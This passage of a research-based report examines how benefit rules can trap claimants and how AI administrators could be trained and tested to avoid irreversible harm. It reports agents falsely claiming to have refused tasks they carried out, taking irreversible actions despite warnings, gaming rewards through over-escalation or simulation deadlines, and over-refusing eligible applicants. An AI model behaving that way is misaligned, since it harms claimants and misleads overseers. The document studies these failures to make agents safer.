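Researchers who study business processes have a similar test. They call a workflow sound if it meets three conditions, which *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* (2020) lists. The most relevant is the "option to complete", meaning that every case can always still reach the end. The others are that nothing remains unfinished when a case ends, and that every step can happen in at least some case. *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026) writes the option to complete as

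$$\forall M \in R(N,[i]) : [o] \in R(N,M)$$

The condition requires that workflow $N$ can still reach its end $o$ from every situation $M$ it can reach from its start $i$. This has the same form as AG EF. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) points out that a correctly drawn workflow can still deadlock, and so fail this condition.

A workflow can pass a soundness check and still trap claimants if the check counts any closed case as finished. Missouri's software denied every SNAP application that still had no interview after 30 days, so those cases always closed. An agency that buys workflow software with a soundness check should therefore ask which endings the check accepts, because a check used to find traps should accept only decisions on the merits.

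### Time, cost and other people's cooperation

Checking only that every situation can eventually lead to a decision on the merits is not enough to protect Keller. If the original rules also let a claimant find a new job, work for a month and apply with her new payslips, every situation would pass this check. But Keller's tablets run out in May, and she wouldn't have new payslips until June.

Some model checkers can handle deadlines by adding clocks to the model. UPPAAL, the checker that Pira and colleagues used, works this way. An agency could then require that a decision be possible within 30 days of any closure:

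$$\mathrm{AG}\,(\text{closed} \Rightarrow \mathrm{EF}_{\le 30}\;\text{merits})$$

It could treat cost similarly by giving each move a price and asking whether the cheapest way out is within the household's budget.

Other people's cooperation is harder to model. An EF check passes if even one path succeeds, and that path may depend on an employer writing promptly or an office answering the phone. Missouri's interview rules would pass, because any caller might get through. Alternating-time temporal logic, an extension of computation tree logic, treats the people and offices involved as players in a game. It can be used to check whether the claimant has a strategy that leads to a decision whatever the others do.

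Taken literally, that test is too strict, because no claimant can force an agency to open its post. A reasonable compromise is to assume that the deciding agency does what the law requires, but assume nothing about employers, landlords or other agencies. The original rules then fail even for a claimant whose employer is still trading, because the employer may refuse to write. With the broader repair, the rules pass for her if she can get her own bank records. Call logs and processing times would show whether the assumption about the agency is true.

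### Checks on real and invented rules

Researchers have tested several parts of this method, but none of the studies below checked whether a benefits procedure always leaves a way to reach a decision.

Pira and colleagues used model checking to look for rules that conflict and rules that can never apply. In their example of five abstract rules, the checker found two that could reach opposite conclusions and another that could never apply. They estimated that the number of states grows only with the square of the number of rules, but their count leaves out the truth values of the facts, which can multiply the total.

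They also concluded that the unreachable rule should be removed, which would be dangerous advice for a benefits agency. The rule applies only when a certain fact is false, and their model started with that fact unknown and included no way to determine whether it was true. A different starting point would have made the rule usable. In a benefits manual, such a rule might be an exemption that only a few claimants need.

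A check for over-restrictive rules comes closer to finding traps. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, call a set of rules over-restrictive if obeying all of them makes some desirable behaviour impossible. Eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, used an early version of the tool to write 233 rules for automated systems such as care robots, and found 40 problems of various kinds. An agency could name "the claimant gets a decision on the merits" as the desirable behaviour. But the check, as defined, only tests whether that behaviour is possible at all. Keller's rules would pass, because most people do get a decision under them.

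Officials may resolve a trap faster if the report leaves out irrelevant values. The tool's early version listed every recorded value at every moment of a conflict. The later version removed more than 80 percent of these values as irrelevant, and all four people who tried both versions solved problems faster with the later one.

Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tested whether language models can write the code. They used section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. For couples who only partly qualify, the section refers to one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which. Suppose the husband meets the two-year test in full and the wife has lived in the house for 12 of the 24 months. Adding their separate limits gives $375,000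 ($250,000 plus half of $250,000), but halving the joint limit of $500,000 gives $250,000.

GPT-4o found this known conflict with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase. Giving it Prolog rules to consult did not improve that result. The final Prolog program, run separately, found the conflict every time and showed that it disappears once both spouses reach 24 months.

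But the program needed substantial correction first. GPT-5 compared an earlier version with a legal scholar's existing code and identified four legal errors. In one, the program contained only one of the two readings, so it could not have found a conflict between them. A checker cannot detect that kind of omission because it searches only what the code contains. The test was also easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the researchers knew the answer in advance and tax regulations had already settled which limit applies.

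Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla applied similar tools to benefit notices. They took 50 CalFresh cases from California's hearing decisions and used OpenAI's o1, a language model, to translate the regulations and the agency's stated reasons into logic. They then used a solver to check whether the reasons and the outcome were consistent with the regulations. The solver searches for values that make all the statements true together, and if none exist, the statements contradict one another.

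In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the reason, it found one and named the income regulation.

They created all the contradictory cases this way, so the study does not show how often real notices break the rules. The system sorted about 98 percent of the cases correctly. It was less accurate at naming the relevant regulation, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. Checking notices would also miss many traps. Keller's notice would correctly say that no proof had arrived by the deadline, which is a permitted reason to close her case.

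### Exceptions to exceptions

An agency could skip the code and ask a language model to apply the written rules directly. Simpson and two colleagues tested this on rules with several layers of exceptions. All three work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compared with the models, so they have a commercial interest in the models doing badly.

The models struggled most with an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. If $A$ means meeting the ordinary requirement, $B$ being 60 or over, $C$ an orbital mission and $D$ having 1,000 hours, an applicant passes this part of the law when

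$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D$$

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of $D$. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused this applicant every time. It answered 61 of 68 cases correctly, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. Ten attempts at each of those seven cases produced no correct answers, so a majority vote would not have helped.

By April, a model with the same name got 67 of the 68 right on the same prompt, although nobody had announced a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. A month later, an agency that had approved either model on its March results would have been using a system with a different error rate.

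Simpson and colleagues also tried to fix the March errors by telling Opus to consider each exemption separately. Missed exemptions fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 hours. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. They tried only one such prompt in detail, and a better one might avoid the trade-off.

Aethis's engine scored 68 out of 68, but this is weak evidence for the engine because the correct answers came from the same formal rules that it ran. GPT-5.4 also got all 68 right in March. The leading models made no mistakes on two real requirements for British citizenship.

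A fairer comparison used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public test of legal reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 answered 91.8 percent correctly on its own, and 94.8 percent when it extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. This modest gain may not all come from the engine. Aethis had prepared and tested the engine's rules for each task, some with expert guidance, while Sonnet alone used the benchmark's standard prompts.

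These errors matter for finding traps because an exemption is often the way out. A model may tell a claimant that she has no options because it overlooked an exemption, or report that a trapped claimant is safe because it invented one.

### Dividing the work

Language models are best used for reading and explaining. They can draft code from a policy manual, match a caseworker's note about a closed firm to "employer gone" in the model of the rules, and explain a failing path to an official in plain words. The checker should do the search, because missing a single path can change the answer and because the checker gives the same result until somebody changes the code.

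The drafts need testing against cases with known answers. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had language models turn tax forms into programs. The best model was 66 percent accurate on its own. When the researchers checked each cell against returns from human-written tax software and had the errors repaired, accuracy reached 100 percent on 51 returns set aside for testing.

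Without such checks, mistakes are easy to miss. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model from January 2024 translated four legal statements into code, and three of the results ran normally but were wrong. Newer models do better, but Kim, Kwack and colleagues still describe such translation as error-prone in *Code-as-Auditor* (2026). They have a second model criticise each draft, which helps but doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since both models may misread a rule in the same way.

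Models have been tested less on benefits policy than on tax law. For the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Georgetown University researchers tried commercial models on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states. They said the understanding of how to use the models for this work was still at an early stage.

Translation errors that hide a trap are worse than those that raise a false alarm. If the code leaves out a real exit, the checker raises a false alarm, which an official can dismiss after reading the rule. If the code includes an exit that does not exist, or leaves out an obstacle, the checker reports no problem and nobody looks further. The checker found the trap in Keller's rules only because the model allowed for an employer going out of business. An agency should therefore cite the rule that creates each exit in the code and add the obstacles that arise only in practice,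 as with identity documents.

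## Training agents to avoid irreversible harm

A model checker can search only the rules and obstacles that somebody has coded. An AI administrator also has to handle late post, unclear notes and claimants who stop answering, so it would help if it had learned to avoid decisions that people cannot recover from. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, have studied this problem for more than a decade, though their experiments involve puzzles, robots and hospital patients rather than benefits.

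### Rewards and values

A reinforcement learner takes an action in some state and receives a number, the reward. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Many methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

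Suppose an AI administrator earns one point for each case it finishes. Closing Ruth Keller's case at the deadline earns as much as approving it and takes less work. Any harm to her when her tablets run out has no effect on the score. The four methods below are each meant to make the administrator take such harm into account.

### Penalties for lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty when an action makes other states harder to reach. In a predictable world, the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps on the quickest route, or 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

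$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';z) - R(s;z),\,0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $s'$ is the baseline, the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing.

In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one kept it movable. The agent could not exactly undo either push. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, therefore treated both as equally bad, and the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the corner push more because that push made more states unreachable, and the agent took the longer route. These were tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues said the exact calculation was not practical in anything more complex.

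Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

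$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_i$ is the Q-value for goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The goals can be random because an action that wrecks something usually makes many goals harder to achieve. As few as five random goals were enough. The full version behaved as intended in all five of the researchers' grid worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an ordinary learner. Turner and colleagues attributed their method's advantage over relative reachability to design choices such as the baseline, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

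### Learning from the order of events

Both penalties require a way to work out what the agent could still do. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from records alone, using the order in which things happen. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, they estimate

$$\psi = \frac{\text{expected pairs in which } s' \text{ comes after } s}{\text{expected pairs containing both } s \text{ and } s'}$$

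The probability that one event comes before another is $\psi$. A dropped glass is always whole before it is broken, so $\psi$ is 1 and the move looks irreversible. A rubber ball goes down and comes back up, so $\psi$ is about 0.5. A neural network learns to put shuffled pairs of events in order, and its confidence in the order is the estimate of $\psi$.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes penalising an agent for irreversible moves or using a filter to block them. In a pole-balancing task, the filter let even an agent that moved at random reach the maximum score of 50,000, while ordinary learners typically scored under 3,000. The penalty worked better for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, because about half the levels require at least one irreversible push.

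The method can use benefit records that nobody has labelled, but the order of events is a poor guide to harm. An approval always comes after an application, so the method would rate approval as highly irreversible even when it harms nobody. The method also struggles once a case stops changing. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that two identical snapshots look the same in either order, so a detector of this kind cannot distinguish harmless rest from permanent entrapment. A claimant who found a job with insurance and one who is stuck may both have files marked "closed" month after month.

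*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a later method that counts how often the agent gets back to a state within a set number of steps, and takes back moves that turn out much worse than expected. In a simple grid with a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent, and further tests showed that taking moves back was the critical part. This result offers little reassurance, because an agency can reinstate a closed case but can't undo a month someone spent without medicine.

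Shaik and Venkataraman tested how learners perform with less room for error. A simulated robot arm moved objects near the edge of a table, with nobody to put them back. As the safety margin shrank, the share of attempts that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent. With a shelf to catch falling objects, the share was zero. In a simpler navigation task, methods designed for safety also got trapped. Only an agent that planned with a learned model of its world eventually found a way past the trap. This was one success in one task, but it fits the idea that avoiding traps requires looking ahead.

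### Dead ends and a value of minus one

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain no matter what anyone does next. Its method, dead-end discovery, gives a reward of −1 for reaching the bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting.

A case that ends badly therefore scores −1 in total, and any other case scores 0. If the chance of a bad end is $p$, the expected score is $-p$. The value of a state assumes the best possible choices from then on, so

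$$V_D(s) = -(\text{lowest achievable chance of the bad end from } s)$$

A value of −1 means that the bad end is certain even with the best choices. With discounting, the value would no longer match the probability of the bad end. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain bad end 50 steps away would have a value of about −0.61, the same as a 61 percent chance of an immediate one.

Suppose a claimant is renewing her coverage, but her proof of eligibility is missing and her medicine will soon run out. If the agent waits, there is a 40 percent chance that a letter from her employer arrives in time. If it phones her and accepts bank records instead, there is a 90 percent chance that she can prove she is eligible. Without proof, her case closes and she cannot regain coverage before the medicine runs out.

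| Situation | Action | Chance of the bad end | $Q_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal open | Wait | 60% | −0.6 |
| Renewal open | Phone and accept bank records | 10% | −0.1 |
| Case closed | Any | 100% | −1 |

Closure gets a value of −1 without anyone labelling it a dead end, because everything that can follow it ends badly. Waiting gets −0.6 because it leads to closure six times in ten. The open renewal has a value of −0.1, so the danger is still avoidable.

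Fatemi and colleagues prove that an agent is safe in a specific sense if its probability of choosing an action never exceeds $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. In the example, the agent could wait in at most 40 percent of such cases, though a sensible agency would phone every time.

### What the intensive-care records showed

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these, 1,881 died. The data contained 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour blocks, and 25 dose combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. One network estimated the chance of death, and a second estimated the chance of recovery as a check. The researchers tested the two networks on data from 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of which they had used for training.

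Estimates from limited data are too rough to rely on a value of exactly −1, so the researchers raised a red flag when the median estimate across the 25 treatments fell below −0.25 on the first network and below 0.75 on the second. A red flag therefore indicated serious danger without proving a dead end.

The method identified 2.7 percent of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. If both rates apply to everyone in the test group, that is about eight correct flags and five false ones, because survivors are much more common. Flags that lasted were more informative, since 32.6 percent of the patients who died stayed red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. The method also marked as harmful more than 12 percent of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death.

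Nobody can rerun a patient's illness to see whether another treatment would have worked. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients most aggressively, which can make a treatment look dangerous when the illness caused the harm. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before their first flag, but they compared only 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. They did not test the method at a second hospital or ask doctors to review its advice.

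In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) improved the warnings by estimating the full range of possible outcomes and judging each treatment by the average of its worst ones. Their method warned 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 percent. Users can choose what share of the worst outcomes to consider, which lets them balance earlier warnings against false alarms.

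### From patients to claimants

Applying dead-end discovery to benefits would mean replacing each part of the medical record. Nobody has reported trying it.

| Intensive care | Benefits |
|---|---|
| Measurements every four hours | Documents, notices, calls and deadlines each week |
| 25 combinations of treatment | Wait, phone, accept other proof, extend, approve or refuse |
| Death | A claimant who qualifies is without the benefit past a set date |
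| Discharge | A correct decision in time |

The definition of the bad outcome has to include the words "who qualifies". Otherwise the agent would treat every correct refusal as a failure and learn to keep ineligible people enrolled.

Hospitals record deaths, but agencies rarely record that they wrongly closed a case. Counting the people who reapplied and won would miss those who never got back in, who are the most likely to be trapped. A network trained on labels from that count could rate the worst closures as harmless. Phoning a random sample of people whose cases were closed would give better labels.

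Even good labels can mislead. *medR* (2026) warns of "superstitious learning" when a system learns only from whether patients lived or died, because a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite good care. Likewise, a claimant with a lawyer may recover from a case closure that would ruin somebody else. *medR* instead rewards signs that a patient is stabilising and uses survival to judge the result. An agency could reward steps such as obtaining acceptable proof before the deadline, then check those steps against who kept their benefits.

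Past records also contain little or no information about help the agency never offered. If the agency has never accepted bank records, a network can't learn from its files that accepting them would work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Zanette that learning from fixed records can require exponentially more data than experimenting, unless the records cover every reachable state. This is another reason to get the exits from the coded rules and use records only to estimate how often people manage to take them.

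### Whose options count

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises attainable utility preservation and a related method for this. It puts a limit on harm to the person receiving care ahead of other objectives.

The difference matters in a benefits office. An AI administrator may be able to reopen a case with one command, so from its side closing the case is easily reversible and carries almost no penalty. Keller cannot reopen it herself. A penalty for her losses would have to use her own routes:

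$$d_c = \sum_o w_o \max\big(R_c(s';o) - R_c(s;o),\,0\big)$$

$R_c(s;o)$ measures how readily the claimant can reach outcome $o$ by steps open to her, and $w_o$ is how much that outcome matters. Suppose reachability falls by 10 percent for each week of delay. If a decision means she needs ten weeks to get coverage instead of two, reachability drops from 0.81 to 0.35. Without this discount, the delay would carry no penalty, because she gets coverage eventually.

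The weights are essential because losing coverage completely would change an average over 1,000 equally weighted states by only 0.001. Averaging over claimants causes the same problem, since an agent could trap one person if that made decisions slightly faster for everyone else. A limit on the harm to each claimant would prevent this.

Dead-end discovery needs a similar change. It calculates values by assuming that the doctor makes the best choices and treating everything the patient does as chance, but whether a claimant is trapped depends on what she can do. An agency could calculate one value for the claimant, assuming that she makes her best choices while the agency follows its usual rules, and another for itself, assuming that it makes the best choices it lawfully can. If the claimant's value is −1 and the agency's is close to 0, she is trapped but the agency can release her. Keller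 was in this position if the agency had the power to accept bank records. This adaptation is also only a proposal.

### Why neither waiting nor approving is safe

Researchers tried several baselines for measuring an agent's effects before choosing to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, their agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner eating it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The step-by-step comparison fixed both problems.

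Penalising an agent for changes relative to inaction does not work where inaction causes harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The same problem arises in a benefit case with a deadline. If Keller's case will close automatically at midnight, an agent that closes it at eleven gets almost no penalty, and one that lets the deadline pass gets none.

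Attainable utility preservation could discourage an agent from helping someone who is trapped, because it penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalised both so that an agent would have no incentive to avoid being switched off. Applied to a claimant's options, the method would penalise an agent for extending her deadline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the level of caution as an agent works, but still measures its actions against a conservative default such as deferring or doing nothing.

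Approving every doubtful case is also unsafe. Suppose an agent approves 100 claims of $300 a month without proof, and ten claimants do not qualify. If auditors find the mistakes after a year, each of the ten owes $3,600, which they have probably spent. A fraud penalty could multiply the debt, as it did in Michigan.

| Default | A claimant who qualifies | A claimant who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Let the deadline pass | Loses the benefit | Owes nothing |
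| Approve, and recover any mistake | Keeps the benefit | Owes every payment |
| Pause the deadline and keep paying, with no recovery from honest claimants | Keeps the benefit | Owes nothing |

The last default is the safest for claimants, and an agency could use it as the baseline for measuring harm. But this default costs public money, requires legal authority, and might lead some people to delay on purpose. A time limit on the pause would cap the cost, but the agent would then have to act before that deadline too.

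### Written principles with reasons

Developers can also train a language-model agent on a written principle, such as "Before you close a case, work out how this person could get it reopened, because ordinary proof may no longer exist." The agent drafts decisions, a second model rates them against the principle, and the developers train the agent to produce drafts like the higher-rated ones. Overman and Bayati cite Constitutional AI, a 2022 method of this kind, as showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

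The reason behind a rule matters because it applies to cases the rule doesn't list. For example, the reason for a rule about employers that have closed also applies when a landlord has died, which the rule itself would not cover. No one has tested whether agents would extend the principle this way in benefit cases.

Written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking irreversible actions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, five written policies for office work, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. In 498 tasks, the model took 94 irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without confirmation. Larger models may do better, and the researchers did not train the model on the policies before putting them in its prompt.

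An agent could game this kind of training by convincingly describing a way out without checking that it exists. The judge should therefore compare the way out the agent names with the rule checker's result, rather than score how thoughtful the explanation sounds.

### Worked cases labelled by a checker

A rule checker could also produce training examples. A developer would choose a claimant's circumstances, run the checker, and turn the facts into a realistic file with notes and letters. The example would show the agent recognising that the claimant has no way out and taking a suitable action. Each example of a trapped claimant should be paired with a nearly identical one that has a way out, much as Shaik and Venkataraman paired each irreversible task with a reversible copy.

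Kovalenko and Redchych come closest to testing this approach. They labelled each office tool by its effect on the world, and a program replayed every sequence of actions to check whether it was safe. Sending an email counted as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it, even though it adds only one message to a mailbox. By the same standard, closing a case is a serious action even if it changes only one field in a database.

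Training on correct examples raised the model's success rate from 53 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 percent in an online shop with tools it had never seen. Adding examples of mistakes gave no further benefit. The habit of asking before an irreversible action carried over only partly to the shop, because the model had linked it to particular tool names. None of the training methods compared taught the model to ask which of two people with the same first name the user meant.

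An agent trained mostly on cases about closed employers might likewise learn to react to any mention of a closed employer without learning to check whether the person has a way out. The training cases should therefore include traps with many different causes, as well as cases in which an employer has closed but other proof is available. An agent could also learn to stop too often if stopping to ask an official is the right answer in too many of its training cases. Stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool" in public training data cut the small model's score on one test of tool use from 88.0 to 31.4.

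The agent will also learn the checker's mistakes. If the code lists an exit that doesn't exist in reality, every example will teach the agent to send claimants there.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulated agency

In a simulated agency, an agent could practise on invented claimants with hidden circumstances, such as an employer about to close. A rule engine would apply the deadlines, and the reward would depend on what happened to each claimant. The simulator could restart after every case. In Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments, learners that could restart kept learning and never got permanently trapped, while most learners without restarts got stuck. That is a good reason not to let an agent learn by trial and error on real claimants.

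Researchers can also use a simulator to detect harm without waiting months for it to appear. Shaik and Venkataraman saved the state of their simulation, searched for a way back, and then restored the saved state, which let them label 44.9 million recorded steps. Their search could miss a way back, but a model checker could search a small set of coded rules completely.

Researchers have trained agents to avoid irreversible harm in medical conversations, but not in benefit traps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that average rewards can hide rare dangers. Only two of its 60 diagnostic test cases were high-risk, so an agent could fail both and still get 97 percent right. The paper also warns that an agent can improve on high-risk cases by escalating many cases, which causes unnecessary intervention in harmless ones.

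The same thing could happen in a simulated agency if the reward favours escalation, which here means passing a case to an official with the authority to decide it differently. Let $p$ be the share of claimants who are trapped, $M$ the penalty for missing one and $c$ the cost of an escalation. An agent that cannot tell the cases apart does best by escalating all of them whenever

$$pM > c$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 claimants are trapped, and an agent loses 10 points for each trap it misses and 0.1 for each case it escalates. It loses 200 points if it ignores traps, 100 if it escalates everyone, and 2 if it escalates only the trapped claimants. The agent might settle on escalating everyone before it learns to recognise traps. Raising the escalation penalty above 0.2 would make ignoring traps the better blanket policy. Training on equal numbers of trapped cases and near-identical safe ones would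 help, because either blanket policy would then be wrong half the time. The developer would then need to retune the agent for a real caseload, in which traps are much rarer.

An agent might also exploit the end of the simulation. If each case stops after 60 days, the agent could delay a harmful closure until day 61. Counting every claimant who is still stuck on the last day as a bad outcome would remove this advantage.

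Simulated claimants may also be too cooperative. Kovalenko and Redchych's scripted user always confirmed a proposal and supplied missing information when asked. An agent that practised on such claimants could learn to expect that one phone call will resolve any case. Basing the simulation on real call logs and response rates would make it harder and more useful, including for cases where claimants never pick up.

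## Testing whether agents notice traps

An agent that does well in the simulated agency where it trained may have learned the simulator's habits and little about traps. It therefore needs a separate test, which should measure three abilities:

- **Recognising an irreversible action.** The agent knows when it cannot take back something it is about to do, such as sending an email.
- **Foreseeing a dead end.** The agent can work out that a claimant will have no workable way to the outcome they qualify for.
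- **Acting on that knowledge.** The agent does something different because of what it has worked out.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might know that the agency can reopen Ruth Keller's case without seeing that Keller herself has no way to get it reopened. It could also explain her situation correctly in her file and then close the case as usual.

Most existing tests concern the agent's own actions, and few ask what another person will be able to do afterwards.

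### Agents that act before they check

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a sound task and a version with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. To get a pair right, an agent must complete the sound task and explicitly refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25 percent.

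The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and the average was 45.7 percent. On average, models passed 80.6 percent of the sound tasks but only 59.1 percent of the unsound ones. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back. Newer models have come out since the test.

In 2.6 percent of runs on unsound tasks, the agent went ahead and then claimed that it had refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten runs where the task involved changing something. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In a benefits office, an agent might close a claimant's case and tell her that it was paused. She would then see no reason to appeal before the deadline passed.

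The agent could see some of the problems only while using its tools. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, it had already seen the warning in a tool's output and carried on. The models did worst on conflicting evidence, getting 28 percent of pairs right on average. Australia's Robodebt files contained this kind of conflict, such as an employer's note that contradicted the tax record. The models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something. They refused 63 percent of the unsound ones, and 62 percent of the unsound tasks that asked only for information.

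### What the tools show

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied how much an agent's search revealed. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. The table gives the share of runs in which agents took the irreversible action, across 16 such tasks. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

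| What the search returns | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful, but only when a tool's output signals a problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every agent. If the tools return the same results in two situations, an agent cannot behave differently in them until it asks the user a question.

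The same limit applies to Keller's case. A wage database returns "no record" whether her employer failed to report her wages or she never worked there. An agent needs another source or a phone call to tell the two apart. A fair test must therefore put the decisive fact somewhere the agent can find it, or let the agent ask.

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents in a retail benchmark where some customers had a namesake with the same zip code. When the lookup returned the namesake first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about one in five. Requiring the customer's street address for the lookup eliminated the mistake, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without a namesake. This result depends on the customer being truthful and knowing the address on file. In a benefits office, the same check could lock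 out a claimant whose file still has an old address.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

Another approach is to check each action before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed tool call. It scores each step from 0, for an irreversible effect, to 1, for an exact reversal, using relationships that a person has written down for each tool. The whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step $u$:

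$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tried it with six models in three customer-service settings. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. Stronger models often did worse with the gate. For example, gpt-oss-120B's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the gate prevented.

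Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes. R0 includes read-only lookups, and R4 includes giving information to outsiders, which nobody can take back. An action counts as fully restorable only if three conditions hold:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or system that acted can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

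These judgements are difficult even for ordinary software. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 and thought 67 of the others understated how hard something would be to undo.

The classes describe what the person or system taking the action can restore, so a benefits agency would also have to classify each action by what the claimant can restore. Even then, a gate on tool calls would miss traps caused by inaction, because there is no call to block if Keller's deadline passes while the agent does nothing.

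### Correct verdicts and wrong actions

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why a model may correctly judge that a rule forbids an action and still prefer to take it. They gave three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B) the same workplace scenarios in two forms. The models judged whether to allow or block an action in one form and chose among several actions in the other.

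The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in a way that reliably shifted their verdicts towards "block". At the standard strength, this affected the models' choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as much as a change designed to influence that choice directly. The relevant information was still present as the models chose, because a simple classifier could detect it in their internal activity.

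However, asking an agent to write its verdict before it acts may help. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Mistral's internal state with one from a matching scenario under a different policy. The model's later choice barely moved if the written verdict stayed the same, but shifted strongly when the verdict changed. The study measured preferences among listed actions in simulated scenarios, so the size of the gap between verdict and action in real casework is unknown. A test should still score what an agent does separately from what it writes.

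### Recognising that no route exists

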